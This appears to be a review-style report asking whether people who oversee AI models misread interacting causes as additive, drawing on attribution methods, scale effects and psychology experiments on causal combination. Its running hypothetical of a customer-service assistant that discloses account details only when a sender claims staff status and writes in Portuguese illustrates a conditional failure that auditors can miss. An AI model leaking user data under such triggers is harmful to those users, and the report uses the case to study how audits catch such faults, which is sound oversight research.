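# Do people who oversee AI models mistake interacting causes for additive ones?

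## Additive effects, interactions, and what the question asks

Human oversight of AI models means checking what a model does and, as far as possible, why. An overseer is anyone who judges a model's behaviour or reasoning, such as a doctor with a computed risk score or a safety researcher with a transcript. An auditor is an overseer who searches the model for faults. Both often work from an explanation of the model's output. One common kind of explanation lists the parts of the input with a number for how much each one counted. For a refused loan, the list might give one number for income and another for length of employment.

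Overseers can easily read such a list as a sum, whether or not the model computed anything like one. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) give the phrase "not good" as a simple example. The two words together make a film review negative, and no score for "good" alone conveys that. They also point out that the most popular explanation methods look at the effect of each feature individually. If overseers read lists as sums and models do not compute sums, overseers will make some mistakes. How often, in which direction and with what consequences are open questions, and answering them requires a few definitions.

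An input feature is a part of what goes into a model, such as a table column, a word or a sentence. An internal feature is a direction in a network's activations (the numbers its layers pass forward) that represents a property of the input. A layer can store more of these features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one output. Training examples and a model's own components can also be given attributions. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which presents a method for finding interactions in language models, applies its method to both.

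Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from explanation and interpretability, two terms often used in its place. Explanation is broader and includes examples, rules and counterfactuals. Interpretability is a property of the model, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure. An explanation format, then, is the form in which an overseer receives the information, such as a ranked list of scores, a heatmap, a rule or a diagram.

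A conditional failure is a fault that appears only when two or more conditions hold together. For example, a customer-service assistant might give out account details only when the sender claims to be staff and writes in Portuguese. An auditor who tests a staff claim in English and an ordinary request in Portuguese would find nothing wrong.

### Measuring an interaction

A function is additive if its output is a constant plus one separate term for each input. With two inputs,

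f(x) = b + g1(x1) + g2(x2).

The terms g1 and g2 can have any shape, so an additive function need not be linear. For example, a risk score that climbs steeply with age and then levels off can still be additive. But the effect of x1 cannot depend on x2.

Now let each input be either absent (0) or present (1). That leaves four cases, and one number built from them measures the interaction, the second difference:

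f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The second difference can be read as a comparison of two effects. Adding the first input changes the output by f(1,1) − f(0,1) when the second input is present, and by f(1,0) − f(0,0) when it is absent. The second difference is the first change minus the second. If f is additive, both changes equal g1(1) − g1(0), so the second difference is zero. Conversely, if the second difference is zero, f is additive, as Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) show in *How does this interaction affect me?* Any three of the four values fix a plane, and the second difference is the amount by which the fourth value differs from the plane's value at that point. An interaction is therefore the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects.

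| Rule | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND (all causes needed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR (any one is enough) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR (one but not both) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The AND rule is also called the conjunctive rule, and the OR rule is also called the disjunctive rule. A positive value means the inputs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, which is called synergy. OR has a negative value because the second cause adds nothing once the first is present, which is called redundancy. *ProxySPEX* found both kinds among the training images of an image classifier. Near-duplicate images were redundant, while images from different classes sometimes worked in synergy. XOR also has a negative value, but it isn't redundancy, because the second input reverses the effect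 of the first.

The imaginary assistant follows the AND rule, which makes it awkward to give each condition a single number. Adding the staff claim to a harmless English message changes nothing, so its effect is 0. Removing the claim from the failing message makes the fault disappear, so its effect is 1. Both are fair measurements. Sarpong and Commey point out that every additive attribution compares the prediction with a reference, whether or not anyone states it. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added, would give the staff claim one half. With an additive function, the staff claim would make the same difference in either language, so the problem would not arise.

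Interactions can involve more than two inputs, and the order of an interaction is the number of inputs that must be considered together. Suppose the assistant fails only when a staff claim, Portuguese and a very long conversation occur together. The second difference for staff claim and Portuguese is then 0 in short conversations and 1 in very long ones, so an auditor who checks the pair only in short conversations misses the interaction. Tsang and colleagues' detector partly addresses this by computing the second difference twice, once with all the other features as they are in the case at hand and once with them at a neutral baseline. Checking every setting is feasible only for small problems, since twenty yes-or-no conditions make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million complete combinations.

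### The same numbers on different scales

The second difference depends on the scale used to measure the output. A product is the textbook example of an interaction, but its logarithm is additive: log(x1·x2) = log(x1) + log(x2). *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) devotes a section to this puzzle and concludes that the logarithm of a product contains no interaction.

For AI models, the scales that matter most are probability and log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and many classifiers add up evidence on this scale before converting the total into a probability. If an output has log-odds of −3 when both inputs are absent, and each input adds 2, the log-odds in the four cases are −3, −1, −1 and 1, and the second difference is 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.05, 0.27, 0.27 and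 0.73, and their second difference is 0.73 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.24, a sizeable positive interaction.

Medical statisticians can also compare ratios of risks. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* multiplies the "both" probability by the "neither" probability and divides by the product of the other two, with a result of 1 meaning no interaction. Here the result is about 0.48. Each input alone multiplies the baseline risk by nearly 6, so two independent multipliers would raise it about 32-fold, but the actual rise is about 15-fold. Whether the inputs interact can't be answered without naming the scale, because the same four probabilities give a positive interaction on one scale, a negative one on another and none on a third. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on neurodevelopmental disorders, warns of this change of direction. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation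 using observational data*, if two factors both cause an outcome, the size of one factor's effect will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

The choice of scale matters in practice, as a recent genetics study shows. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, tested whether genetic scores have different effects in men and women, using data on some 300,000 people. For height in centimetres, the interaction with sex was highly significant. On a log scale it was no longer significant, as one would expect if genes change height by a percentage and men are taller to begin with. Across 32 traits, a log transformation removed 23% of the significant interactions with sex. For testosterone, the interactions largely remained on every scale the researchers tried.

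XOR is a clear example of an interaction that no order-preserving rescaling can remove, because the first input raises the output when the second is 0 and lowers it when the second is 1. The interactions in the table's strict AND and OR rules also remain, because three of the four cases still share a value and the fourth still differs, whatever two distinct numbers replace 0 and 1. A change of scale can, however, remove the interaction in a graded pattern, where each input raises the output on its own and raises it further when the other is present.

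Language models seem to produce many effects of the graded kind. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) varied incidental wording around two-choice questions and fitted an additive formula to the log-odds of the answers. Across combinations of model and question, the formula typically accounted for about three quarters of the variation in new prompts (a median R² of about 0.75). Because the wording had no bearing on the question, the result is little evidence about pairs like "not good", but it does mean that nobody can assume strong interactions on the log-odds scale.

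Causes that add in log-odds can also look like an interaction to an auditor. Suppose a fault starts at log-odds of −6 and each of two conditions adds 3. The fault then occurs in about 0.2% of cases with neither condition, 5% with either one and 50% with both. Someone who sees only a handful of the model's answers at a time would see what looks like a conditional failure, although the two effects add in log-odds. *Annual Research Review* treats absolute rates as the right scale for public health, where the number of cases matters, but says a question about mechanism may call for another. The same distinction applies to AI models. An auditor who wants to know how often harm will occur needs absolute rates, while a researcher who wants to know what the network computes may need a different scale. The two can disagree about whether an interaction exists without either being wrong.

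### Independent causes and additive causes

Much of the evidence about people comes from psychology, where the usual starting point is a formula called noisy-OR. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, set it beside the linear form. Let two causes have strengths w0 and w1, meaning the probability that each produces the effect when it acts alone. On the linear form the probability with both present is w0 + w1. On the noisy-OR form each cause gets its own independent opportunity to produce the effect, and the probability is

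w0 + w1 − w0w1.

When two causes with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 act independently, the effect occurs with probability 0.8. It fails to occur only if both causes fail, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Adding the strengths would give 1.1, which cannot be a probability.

So two independent causes still show a second difference of 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.3 on the probability scale. This is again due to the scale, since the logarithm of the probability that the effect does not occur is additive here (log 0.4 + log 0.5 = log 0.2). Danks (2018), in *Privileged (Default) Causal Cognition*, covers both forms with a single expression, x + y − xy/U, where x and y are the separate effects and U is the largest value the outcome can take. When U is 1, the expression is noisy-OR. As U grows without limit, the last term vanishes, leaving a sum. Danks argues that this expression is the right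 default for anyone who assumes that causes work independently, and suggests that people may shift between the two forms depending on whether they picture the effect as all-or-nothing or as a matter of degree. That suggestion is plausible but was untested at the time.

A default to OR is a default to independent causes. Independence is related to additivity but is not the same thing, so an experiment in which people favour OR over AND does not show that they add effects. Liljeholm (2015), in *How multiple causes combine*, treats independence as an assumption that people can revise rather than a fixed belief. When 108 students judged whether medicines caused headaches, they were less certain about a medicine whose effect in combination differed from its effect alone, which suggests that they noticed the difference.

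The choice between adding and noisy-OR matters little for conditional failures. If neither condition alone ever produces the fault, both strengths are zero, and both rules predict zero for the pair. An auditor who uses either rule by default would expect the staff claim in Portuguese to be safe.

### Four claims

The worry about overseers combines four claims:

1. People default to additive combination when they judge several causes.
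2. Models compute with interactions.
3. Common explanation formats hide those interactions.
4. Auditors therefore miss faults.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Experiments on human judgement can establish how people combine causes without involving an AI model. Whether a model relies on interactions can be measured on the model itself, at a stated scale, without human participants. Showing that an explanation format hides interactions requires finding models that combine their inputs differently but look alike to a person reading that format. Showing that auditors miss faults as a result requires audits with known faults in which only the format, or how auditors read the explanation, varies.

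Papers often conflate what an explanation contains with what its users conclude from it. Oh (2026) argues in *Beyond feature attribution* that SHAP and LIME, two widely used attribution methods, absorb interactions into the scores of individual features, and that users "may" therefore think the model evaluates each feature independently. The experiments, on wine quality, medical insurance charges and synthetic data, are computational and bear only on what the scores contain, so the claim about users is a reasonable guess.

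All four claims could hold in part. People might add up the effects of unfamiliar causes but stop doing so once someone tells them the rule, even though adults have trouble learning AND rules from examples. A model might be close to additive on most inputs and depend heavily on combinations in a few. An overseer might miss an interaction in a list of scores for one case but see it easily when comparing lists for several cases. Auditors might also miss conditional failures because they had 190 pairs to try and never tried the right one, whether or not they read additively. The "therefore" in the last claim is causal, so it holds only to the extent that auditors would catch more faults if they stopped reading additively.

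The misreading is systematic if the errors go in a predictable direction. Suppose an overseer knows a model's output with neither input and with each input alone, and has to predict the output with both. Someone who adds the effects will predict f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0), and the true value minus this prediction is the second difference. The prediction is too low by 1 for an AND rule and too high by 1 for an OR rule. Someone who guesses will scatter around the true value, so the errors will tend to cancel. A study has to score AND and OR cases separately, because if it pools them, people who always add can have an average error of zero. For an auditor, the AND cases are the dangerous ones, because adding underestimates the output.

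## Laboratory studies of how people combine several causes

Psychologists usually test the first claim, that people default to adding, by inventing a rule that turns several pieces of information (cues) into an outcome. They let people learn the rule from examples, then ask them about new combinations of cues. If people always added, their answers would look like sums whatever the rule was. Many answers do, but the share varies with the rule, the wording and the kind of outcome.

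### Adding cues and remembering examples

A group of Swedish psychologists has made the most developed case for an additive default. *Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making* (Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson, 2008) presents their theory, the division-of-labor hypothesis, along with experiments that support it and some that challenge it. In this theory, a person who reasons deliberately keeps a running estimate and adjusts it for one cue at a time. A teacher predicting a student's final grade raises the estimate for a high score on the winter exam, then adjusts it again for the next test. Each adjustment depends only on the current cue, so the result is a sum. To let one cue change the effect of another, the teacher would have to keep the earlier cues in mind while weighing the new one, which strains working memory.

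The theory predicts that when causes interact, people stop trying to work out what each cue does and rely on remembered cases, or exemplars, instead. For example, a teacher gives Lisa an 8 because her test results look like Robin's, and Robin got an 8.

Adding and remembering can produce nearly the same answers on familiar cases, so the researchers needed cases where the answers would differ. Their participants learned to judge the toxicity of an imaginary "Death Bug" that came in 16 kinds, defined by four yes-or-no features such as long or short legs. In the additive version of the task, toxicity was

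50 + 4C1 + 3C2 + 2C3 + C4,

with each C equal to 1 or 0. Participants saw 11 of the 16 kinds, twenty times each, and learned the right answer after every judgment. Then they judged all 16 without feedback. The five new kinds were the two extremes (toxicity 50 and 60) and three from the middle of the range.

Someone who has learned the weights can add them up for the bug with all four features and get 60, higher than any toxicity in training. The researchers' memory model averages the remembered toxicities, which run from 51 to 59, and gives more weight to similar bugs, so it can't reach 60. Similarity starts at 1 and is multiplied by a set factor for each feature that differs. With a factor of 0.1, the model predicts about 57.3 for the new all-features bug and about 58.3 for the familiar bug with a toxicity of 59. A person who relies only on memory should therefore rate the most poisonous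 bug below one that lacks a feature. The middle bugs provide a second check, because someone who adds the weights should judge new bugs as accurately as familiar ones, while someone who relies on memory should do worse on the new ones.

In the other version of the task the features multiplied:

51 + 0.0009875 × e^(4C1 + 3C2 + 2C3 + C4).

Here almost every bug has a toxicity between 51 and 54. The exceptions are the two bugs with all three of the strongest features, which have toxicities of 59 and 72.75, so the rule is close to an AND rule. Participants never saw the 72.75 bug, which has all four features, in training.

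Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2003), in *The Additive Judge*, gave 80 students either an additive or a multiplicative version of the task. The typical error was 2.6 points in the additive version and 5.5 in the multiplicative one. In the additive version, students' judgments of new bugs were consistent with their judgments of old ones. In the multiplicative version, they rated an unseen bug with an actual poison level of 72.75 as less poisonous than a familiar one with a level of 59, as the memory model predicts. The model fits in the 2008 review are consistent with these results. The additive formula fit slightly better than the memory model in the additive task (r² of 0.95 against 0.89) but far worse in the multiplicative task (0.46 against 0.92).

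So the students facing the multiplicative rule were probably not adding, and they still underestimated the most dangerous combination. Memory helps with combinations a person has already seen, but an auditor who relied on remembered cases instead of adding would be no better prepared for a conditional failure that had never come up. The logarithm of the amount by which a bug's toxicity exceeds 51 is a sum of its features, so students who had found that scale could have extrapolated by adding, but nothing in their answers suggests that they found it.

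It is less certain that people can't learn a multiplicative rule. *Representational Shifts in a Multiple-Cue Judgment Task with Continuous Cues* (Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson, 2004) repeated the comparison with 32 students, who judged medicinal herbs on four cues, each running from 0 to 10. In the simpler multiplicative condition, where every cue raised the outcome, the additive formula fitted badly (r² of 0.21). The memory model reached 0.74 and the correct multiplicative formula reached 0.70. Because these two fits are close and the sample is small, the students may have been remembering herbs or may have learned part of the rule.

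The order of the examples also mattered. In another bug experiment, one group saw bugs that each differed from the previous one in a single feature, while the other group saw several features change at once. Changing one feature at a time sped up early learning of the additive rule but slowed early learning of the multiplicative rule. The researchers attribute this to single changes encouraging people to work out a fixed weight for each feature, which doesn't work when the features multiply. Some methods for explaining a model's output also change one input at a time, and they may encourage people to do the same.

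People don't always add, even when the true rule is a sum. Karlsson and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned only whether each bug was harmless or dangerous, a label based on an additive toxicity score. Only 28% of them responded as expected if they were adding, compared with 50% of those who learned the exact toxicity. In another experiment, adding random noise to the toxicity values raised the share from 44% to 84%, presumably because the same bug's value now varied, which made memory less useful. An overseer who sees only "pass" or "fail" is closer to the participants who saw only labels, and so may be less inclined to add by default than the theory's main experiments suggest.

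The results hardest to explain with the theory come from a task in which toxicity peaked for bugs with a middling additive score and fell off on both sides. No order-preserving rescaling makes this rule additive. Participants could have memorized the 11 training bugs, but even in the condition most favorable to learning, only 60% gave judgments that correlated significantly with the true values for bugs they had seen twenty times. Doubling the training to 440 trials didn't help. A separate group did better after the experimenters told them that they could not work out the rule and should memorize the individual bugs.

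Karlsson and colleagues conclude that people choose a strategy and drop it if it does badly early on. In their account, people try adding first, then memory, and return to adding if memory also does badly, and can get stuck there. This is an interpretation of poor performance, and neither model fitted those data well (r² between 0.13 and 0.26), so it is unclear exactly what the participants were doing. There is stronger evidence that the instruction helped, because people who were advised to memorize did better than people who had the same 440 trials without that advice. This is encouraging for anyone who trains auditors.

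### Numbers and words

In many of these tasks, people had to produce a number. Later experiments in the same tradition varied whether the cues appeared as numbers or words. The researchers hypothesized that numbers make people expect a simple arithmetical solution, so numerical cues should help people when the true rule is additive and hinder them when it isn't.

Two experiments supported the idea that words can improve learning when the rule is non-additive. The split between adding and remembering appeared only when the cues were numerical, so what had looked like a general feature of the mind may partly be a result of the format. By the end of training, most participants were doing exact arithmetic or recalling memorized answers, with occasional slips. Researchers had previously assumed that people's judgments were more approximate.

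This matters for explanations of AI models because attributions are numbers. If numerical cues make people expect a sum, a column of signed scores might do so even more, since the scores are in the same units as the output and it makes sense to add them. But participants in these experiments didn't see explanations of AI models. They saw cue values (how strong a feature was) and learned the feature's effect from feedback over many trials, whereas someone reading an attribution is given the effect directly and often gets no feedback. The experiments make it plausible that a numerical format encourages people to read attributions as additive, but they give no estimate of how strongly.

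### Averaging, adding and noisy-OR

The Swedish experiments mostly tested whether people add or remember. Other researchers have studied which rule people use to guess the effect of a combination they have no examples of. Waldmann (2007), in *Combining Versus Analyzing Multiple Causes*, told students in Frankfurt that a blue fluid raised an animal's heart rate by 3 points on a scale and a yellow fluid raised it by 7, then asked what would happen if the animal drank both, mixed together.

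The 96 students who judged the fluids gave different answers depending on the story they read. Half read that the heart rate responded to the strength of the drug, and half that it responded to how good the drug tasted. In the basic version, the mean answer was 7.6 for strength and 5.5 for taste. Most students in the strength group expected more from the mixture than from either fluid alone, while most in the taste group expected something in between, as averaging predicts. This difference makes physical sense, because pouring two drinks together doubles the amount of liquid but doesn't make the mixture twice as sweet.

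These guesses were easy to shift. In another version, the students read that the taste or strength came from a dissolved substance, "corium", and that more of it meant a better taste or a stronger drug. The means rose to 8.4 for strength and 6.6 for taste, and more students in both groups answered above 7. However, Waldmann counted every answer above 7 as adding, so an answer of 8 counted the same as the true sum of 10. His results show that people often expect two causes to have a larger effect than one, but not that they compute a sum.

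The direction of the question also mattered. In a second experiment, 48 students learned that one fluid raised the heart rate by 3 and the mixture raised it by 5, and had to work out the effect of the other fluid. Subtraction gives 2, while treating the mixture as an equal average gives 7. The means were 2.2 for strength and 3.7 for taste, so even the taste group's mean was closer to the subtraction answer. When the same students were then asked to combine a fluid worth 3 with a new one worth 9, they again used different rules for strength and taste, with means of 11.3 and 8.2.

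The contrast was sharper in an experiment on how much animals liked colored shapes. Most students averaged when they had to predict the effect of a combined shape, but about 90% subtracted when they had to split a known total. After the splitting task, most of them added in the next prediction task, and only 17% switched to averaging. When Waldmann replaced the numbered scale with a plain line, the gap between the two tasks shrank but remained. For taste, averaging became the more common choice in both tasks.

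An attribution list divides a known output among the inputs, as the splitting task does. Waldmann's results suggest that this framing can push people towards adding effects they would otherwise average. This is an analogy, because his students did the dividing themselves, while readers of an attribution list see the finished division.

Averaging also departs from additivity as this report defines it. If two fluids have effects of 3 and 7 alone and 5 when mixed, and the effect is 0 with neither, the second difference is 5 − 3 − 7 + 0 = −5. People who average are therefore assuming an interaction, though probably without thinking of it that way.

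Vadillo, Ortega-Castro and colleagues, in *Two Heads Are Better Than One, but How Much?*, compared three rules for combining causes: the sum, the average and noisy-OR, which applies when each cause has an independent chance to produce the effect. In most of their nine experiments, participants read about substances that turn people's eyes pink or make them insensitive to physical beauty, with a success rate for each. They then chose between products that contained two substances. Given the success rates in one version, the rules predict different results, as follows.

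| Product | Separate rates | Sum | Noisy-OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40%, 40% | 80% | 64% | 40% |
| C and E | 80%, 0% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| D and E | 64%, 0% | 64% | 64% | 32% |

Someone who uses noisy-OR should prefer C and E to A and B, and should consider A and B as good as D and E. In the pink-eye and beauty experiments, participants instead preferred A and B to D and E, and either favored A and B over C and E or had no reliable preference between those two pairs. This held for psychology students, 12- and 13-year-olds, and people who saw frequencies or pie charts instead of percentages. In one version, A and B had rates of 60% and 65%, which add up to an impossible 125%, and most participants still chose that pair over one with a combined rate of 96.5% under noisy-OR.

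The choices fit both a sum and an average, and a further test separated the two. Substance E never works, so leaving it out should make no difference to someone who adds or uses noisy-OR. But participants were more likely to choose C or D alone than paired with E. When Vadillo and colleagues asked for numerical estimates, the answers for A and B clustered at the sum and at the average, with few in between, where noisy-OR estimates would fall.

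Noisy-OR predicted people's judgments better when the story made it obvious that the causes were independent. In a coin-tossing game, 49 students chose as noisy-OR predicts, but most of their estimates were still sums or averages, such as 80% or 40% for the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. The correct figure is 64%. In the last experiment, 30 engineering and medicine students judged the dangers of an alien planet, such as drowning in quicksand and electrocution by storms. Most gave the correct combined risk of 75% for two dangers of 50% each, while a third answered 50% or 100%.

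It is hard to describe these results as one systematic error. For the two 40% causes, people who add overshoot the noisy-OR answer by 16 points, and people who average undershoot it by 24. A researcher who looked only at the group's mean could conclude that people are roughly right.

Averaging predicts conditional failures no better than adding or noisy-OR does, since the average of two zero rates is also zero. Evidence that people often average counts against a fixed additive default, but it gives no reason to think that they expect AND rules.

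### Causes as wholes

People add the effects of causes in some tasks and combine them by noisy-OR in others. Park, McGillivray and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal invariance as a tacit aspiration* that both rules express the same assumption, causal invariance, which is that a cause works the same way whatever other causes are present. Invariance implies a sum when the outcome comes in degrees, like the light from two lamps, and noisy-OR when the outcome either happens or doesn't, like a broken bone. The researchers think people aim for invariant causes because knowledge about them can carry over to new situations. On this view, an observed departure from invariance is a sign that something is wrong with the current list of causes.

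Their first experiment varied only whether the outcome seemed graded. Forty-eight students saw a patient react to ragweed pollen. For half of them, the number of red dots on the patient's face increased with the pollen level, and for the other half, seven dots appeared once the level passed a threshold. Both groups then learned that food A produced seven dots and that foods A and X together also produced seven dots. If the reaction is graded, X is probably harmless, since it seems to add nothing. If it is all-or-nothing, X might well be a cause too, because A alone already triggers the full reaction and would hide any effect of X.

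The students' ratings of X followed this logic. When asked how likely X alone was to cause a reaction, those with the graded outcome gave a mean rating of 27 out of 100, and those with the all-or-nothing outcome gave 40. The evidence is modest because the three planned comparisons were significant on one-sided tests (p = 0.025 to 0.045), but the broader test of whether the pattern of ratings differed between the groups was not (p = 0.11).

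The second experiment used invented blood proteins and high blood pressure. In the main condition, students saw that 75% of patients with protein R had high blood pressure, as did 75% of patients with protein S. Before seeing any patients with both proteins, they guessed that 90% of them would have high blood pressure. Noisy-OR gives 94%, and a sum would give 150%. When the students then saw that only 75% of patients with both proteins had high blood pressure, they lowered their estimate for each protein, for example from 78% to 68% for S. In a separate version, where each protein always led to high blood pressure both alone and in combination, the students had no reason to revise their estimates and did not do so.

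Park and colleagues interpret this as people noticing a departure from invariance and repairing their beliefs. But before the second phase, the researchers had told students that any unexpected trend must come from errors in the earlier records. This gave students a reason to revise their estimates of each protein's separate strength, but little reason to ask whether the two proteins interfered with each other. The experiment supports the view that people expect noisy-OR for all-or-nothing outcomes, but it doesn't show how readily they recognize an interaction.

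Bye and Cheng (2022), in *Causal invariance guides inference of empirical integration rules*, tested what people do with causes that clearly interact. They recruited 254 people online to play medical researchers who check whether mineral supplements cause stomachaches. In one condition, the supplements caused stomachaches only in certain pairs. For example, supplements M and O were each harmless alone but together made most patients ill. In the other condition, single supplements caused the stomachaches.

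The test introduced two new supplements, J and K. Participants saw that O and P together were harmless but that O, P, J and K together caused stomachaches. They were then asked whether J and K would cause stomachaches without O and P. People in the pair condition had so far learned only about single supplements that needed a partner. If they applied that lesson here, they might suspect that J and K needed O and P, or they might decline to guess. If they treated a working pair as one cause, they should expect J and K to be enough.

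The results favored the whole-cause account. People can apparently accept that two components interact and then treat the pair as a single cause that acts independently of everything else. This makes additive and interactive thinking less distinct, since someone who adds up whole causes makes no mistake if they have grouped the components correctly. An overseer's list, for example, could include "claims to be staff and writes in Portuguese" as one cause.

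But a person has to discover the unit first. Bye and Cheng's participants saw each supplement alone and the harmful pairs together. They also had to pass a memory test, and they could see a summary of all 31 learning trials when they answered. An auditor who has never tried the staff claim in Portuguese has seen no departure from invariance, and so has no reason to revise anything.

### Experts, and how well a sum can fit

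Most participants in these experiments were students judging invented bugs, drugs and proteins. Overseers will often have experience in the field they work in, so it matters whether expertise makes judgment less additive. *Is there something special with probabilities?* (Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer, 2015) summarizes research showing that experts and novices alike tend to use only a few of the available cues, apply them inconsistently, and produce judgments that a linear sum describes well, even where the true relationships are not additive.

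In 1968 Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer published an analysis of radiologists who rated how likely a stomach ulcer was to be malignant. The cases combined X-ray signs systematically, so the researchers could use analysis of variance to divide the variation in the ratings into the separate effect of each sign and the interactions among signs. No single interaction explained more than a few per cent of the variation in any radiologist's ratings, although radiologists describe their work as reading patterns in which the meaning of one sign depends on the others.

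A linear model can describe the radiologists' answers well even if they didn't reach them by adding. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan explained in 1974 that linear models fit many non-additive processes well, especially when increasing a cue always moves the outcome in the same direction.

An additive formula can closely fit the ratings of a judge who doesn't add. Suppose a judge multiplies two cues, each of which can be 1, 2 or 3, and sees every combination equally often. The best additive formula explains 92% of the variation in the ratings. Now suppose a judge follows a strict AND rule, rating a case 1 if two signs are both present and 0 otherwise, and the signs occur independently. Even though the rule stays the same, the fit of the best additive formula depends on how common the signs are. It explains 67% of the variation if each sign appears in half the cases, 95% if each appears in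 90% of cases, and only 18% if each appears in 10%.

Juslin and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance of at least one error on a production line with four independent steps. With error rates of 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, the exact answer is 7.8%, and adding the rates gives 8%. In a simulation of 10,000 such problems, with error rates of up to 25% per step, the sum had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact answer. A researcher who looked only at correlations could hardly tell a person who adds from one who uses the correct formula. Juslin and colleagues also examined people's mistakes and concluded that, in all but the simplest cases, people rely on additive shortcuts where the correct rule multiplies.

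The bug experiments deal with the objection better than the clinical studies do, because they test people on withheld cases where adding and remembering give different answers. A sum that fits ordinary cases well may fail badly on the bug with all four features. The questions used by Waldmann and by Vadillo and colleagues work similarly, since each rule gives a different value for the unseen pair.

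Analysis of variance is weakest at detecting conditional failures. Suppose a radiologist adds up six yes-or-no signs but treats one exact combination of all six as an emergency, and rates it two standard deviations higher than the sum would suggest. In a study that uses all 64 combinations equally often, the analysis spreads the effect of that one combination evenly over the six separate effects and 57 possible interactions, so each interaction accounts for only about a tenth of one per cent of the variation. The radiologist would appear to be only adding the signs, despite handling the dangerous case correctly. A study would have to examine the ratings of that one combination to detect the exception.

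## Experiments on learning that two causes must occur together

It is hard to predict what a combination will do before seeing it, so a fairer test of how people reason is whether they recognize an AND rule after watching it operate. Developmental psychologists' standard task for this is the blicket detector, a box that lights up or plays music when someone puts certain objects, called "blickets", on it. Blickets look like any other object, so people must work out from the box's behavior which objects are blickets, and whether one is enough (an OR rule) or the box needs two together (an AND rule).

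In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) gave the task to young children and university students. Everyone first watched an experimenter try three objects on the machine, alone and in pairs. There were two kinds of training, which used the same objects in the same order and differed only in when the machine came on.

| On the machine | AND training | OR training |
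|---|---|---|
| A | off | on |
| B | off | off |
| C | off | on |
| A and B | off | on |
| A and C | on | on |
| B and C | off | on |

The experimenter then brought out three new objects, D, E and F. On its own, D failed to turn on the machine three times and E failed once, but D and F together turned it on. The experimenter never tested F alone. If one blicket is enough, D can't be a blicket, because it failed alone, so F must be one. If the machine needs two, D and F are both blickets. A person's answer about D therefore shows which rule they carried over from the training.

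After AND training, 63% of the children but 22% of the adults said that D was a blicket. In a second experiment, where everyone saw two sets of training objects first, the figures were 92% of 25 children and 25% of 28 adults. When asked to choose objects to turn the machine on, most of the children (21 of 25) chose more than one, while most of the adults (18 of 28) chose only one. Because the adults also acted as if one object was enough, they were not just using the word "blicket" more strictly than the children.

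Adults might have special expectations about electrical devices, so Lucas and colleagues replaced the machine with a toy bear that sneezed at certain flowers. None of the 27 adults in this version identified flower D as a cause. When asked which flowers to keep away from the bear, 21 named only F. The second answer is weaker evidence of how they reasoned, because removing one of two necessary flowers would also stop the sneezing.

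Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, tested the ages between four and adulthood. The share who called D a blicket after AND training was 92% at age four, 56% at six to seven, 60% at nine to eleven, 28% at twelve to fourteen and 25% among adults. The figures for the youngest and oldest groups come from the 2014 experiment, so they don't independently confirm it. Wente, Kimura and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Learning Across Culture and Socioeconomic Status*, provide independent support. They gave the same task to 90 children and 145 undergraduates in Peru and found broadly the same pattern as in the United States.

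These results show a default to OR, which differs from a default to adding, although someone who added the objects' separate effects would also give D no credit.

### A strong prior or a missing hypothesis

Adults may consider the AND rule and reject it as improbable, or they may never think of it. Lucas and colleagues modeled the first possibility with a curve for the probability that the machine turns on:

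P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b))).

Here n is the number of blickets on the machine, b is roughly the number it needs, and g is how reliably it responds. With g at 10 and b at 0.2, a single blicket almost always works. With b at 1.2, one blicket works about 12% of the time and two almost always do. The adults' answers fitted a firm expectation that b is close to 0.2 (a variance of 0.05), while the children's fitted a loose expectation around 1.2 (a variance of 1.9). The model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with people's judgments. But the researchers had chosen these expectations to fit the judgments, so the match shows only that a firm expectation could produce such judgments.

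A prior for OR can't be the full explanation, because a perfectly reliable OR machine could not have behaved as the AND machine did in training. Anyone who keeps the OR rule must believe that the machine sometimes fails. Suppose it fails with probability q when it should turn on. The best OR explanation is that only C (or only A) is a blicket and the machine failed in two of the three tests that included that object. The AND rule requires no failures, so one set of training favors it by a factor of 1/q². If the machine fails 10% of the time, two sets favor AND by 10,000 to 1. If it fails half the time, they favor AND by only 16 to 1. An adult who sticks with OR must therefore have an extreme prior, think the machine is very unreliable, or not be comparing the two rules.

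In *I Never Even Considered That!*, Rett, Bonawitz and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these accounts. In one experiment they varied what adults learned about the machine's reliability, and in another they varied its physical design. They concluded that believing the machine is unreliable probably does not fully explain the failures, and that adults often fail to think of the AND hypothesis. Their report is a one-page abstract without figures, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge.

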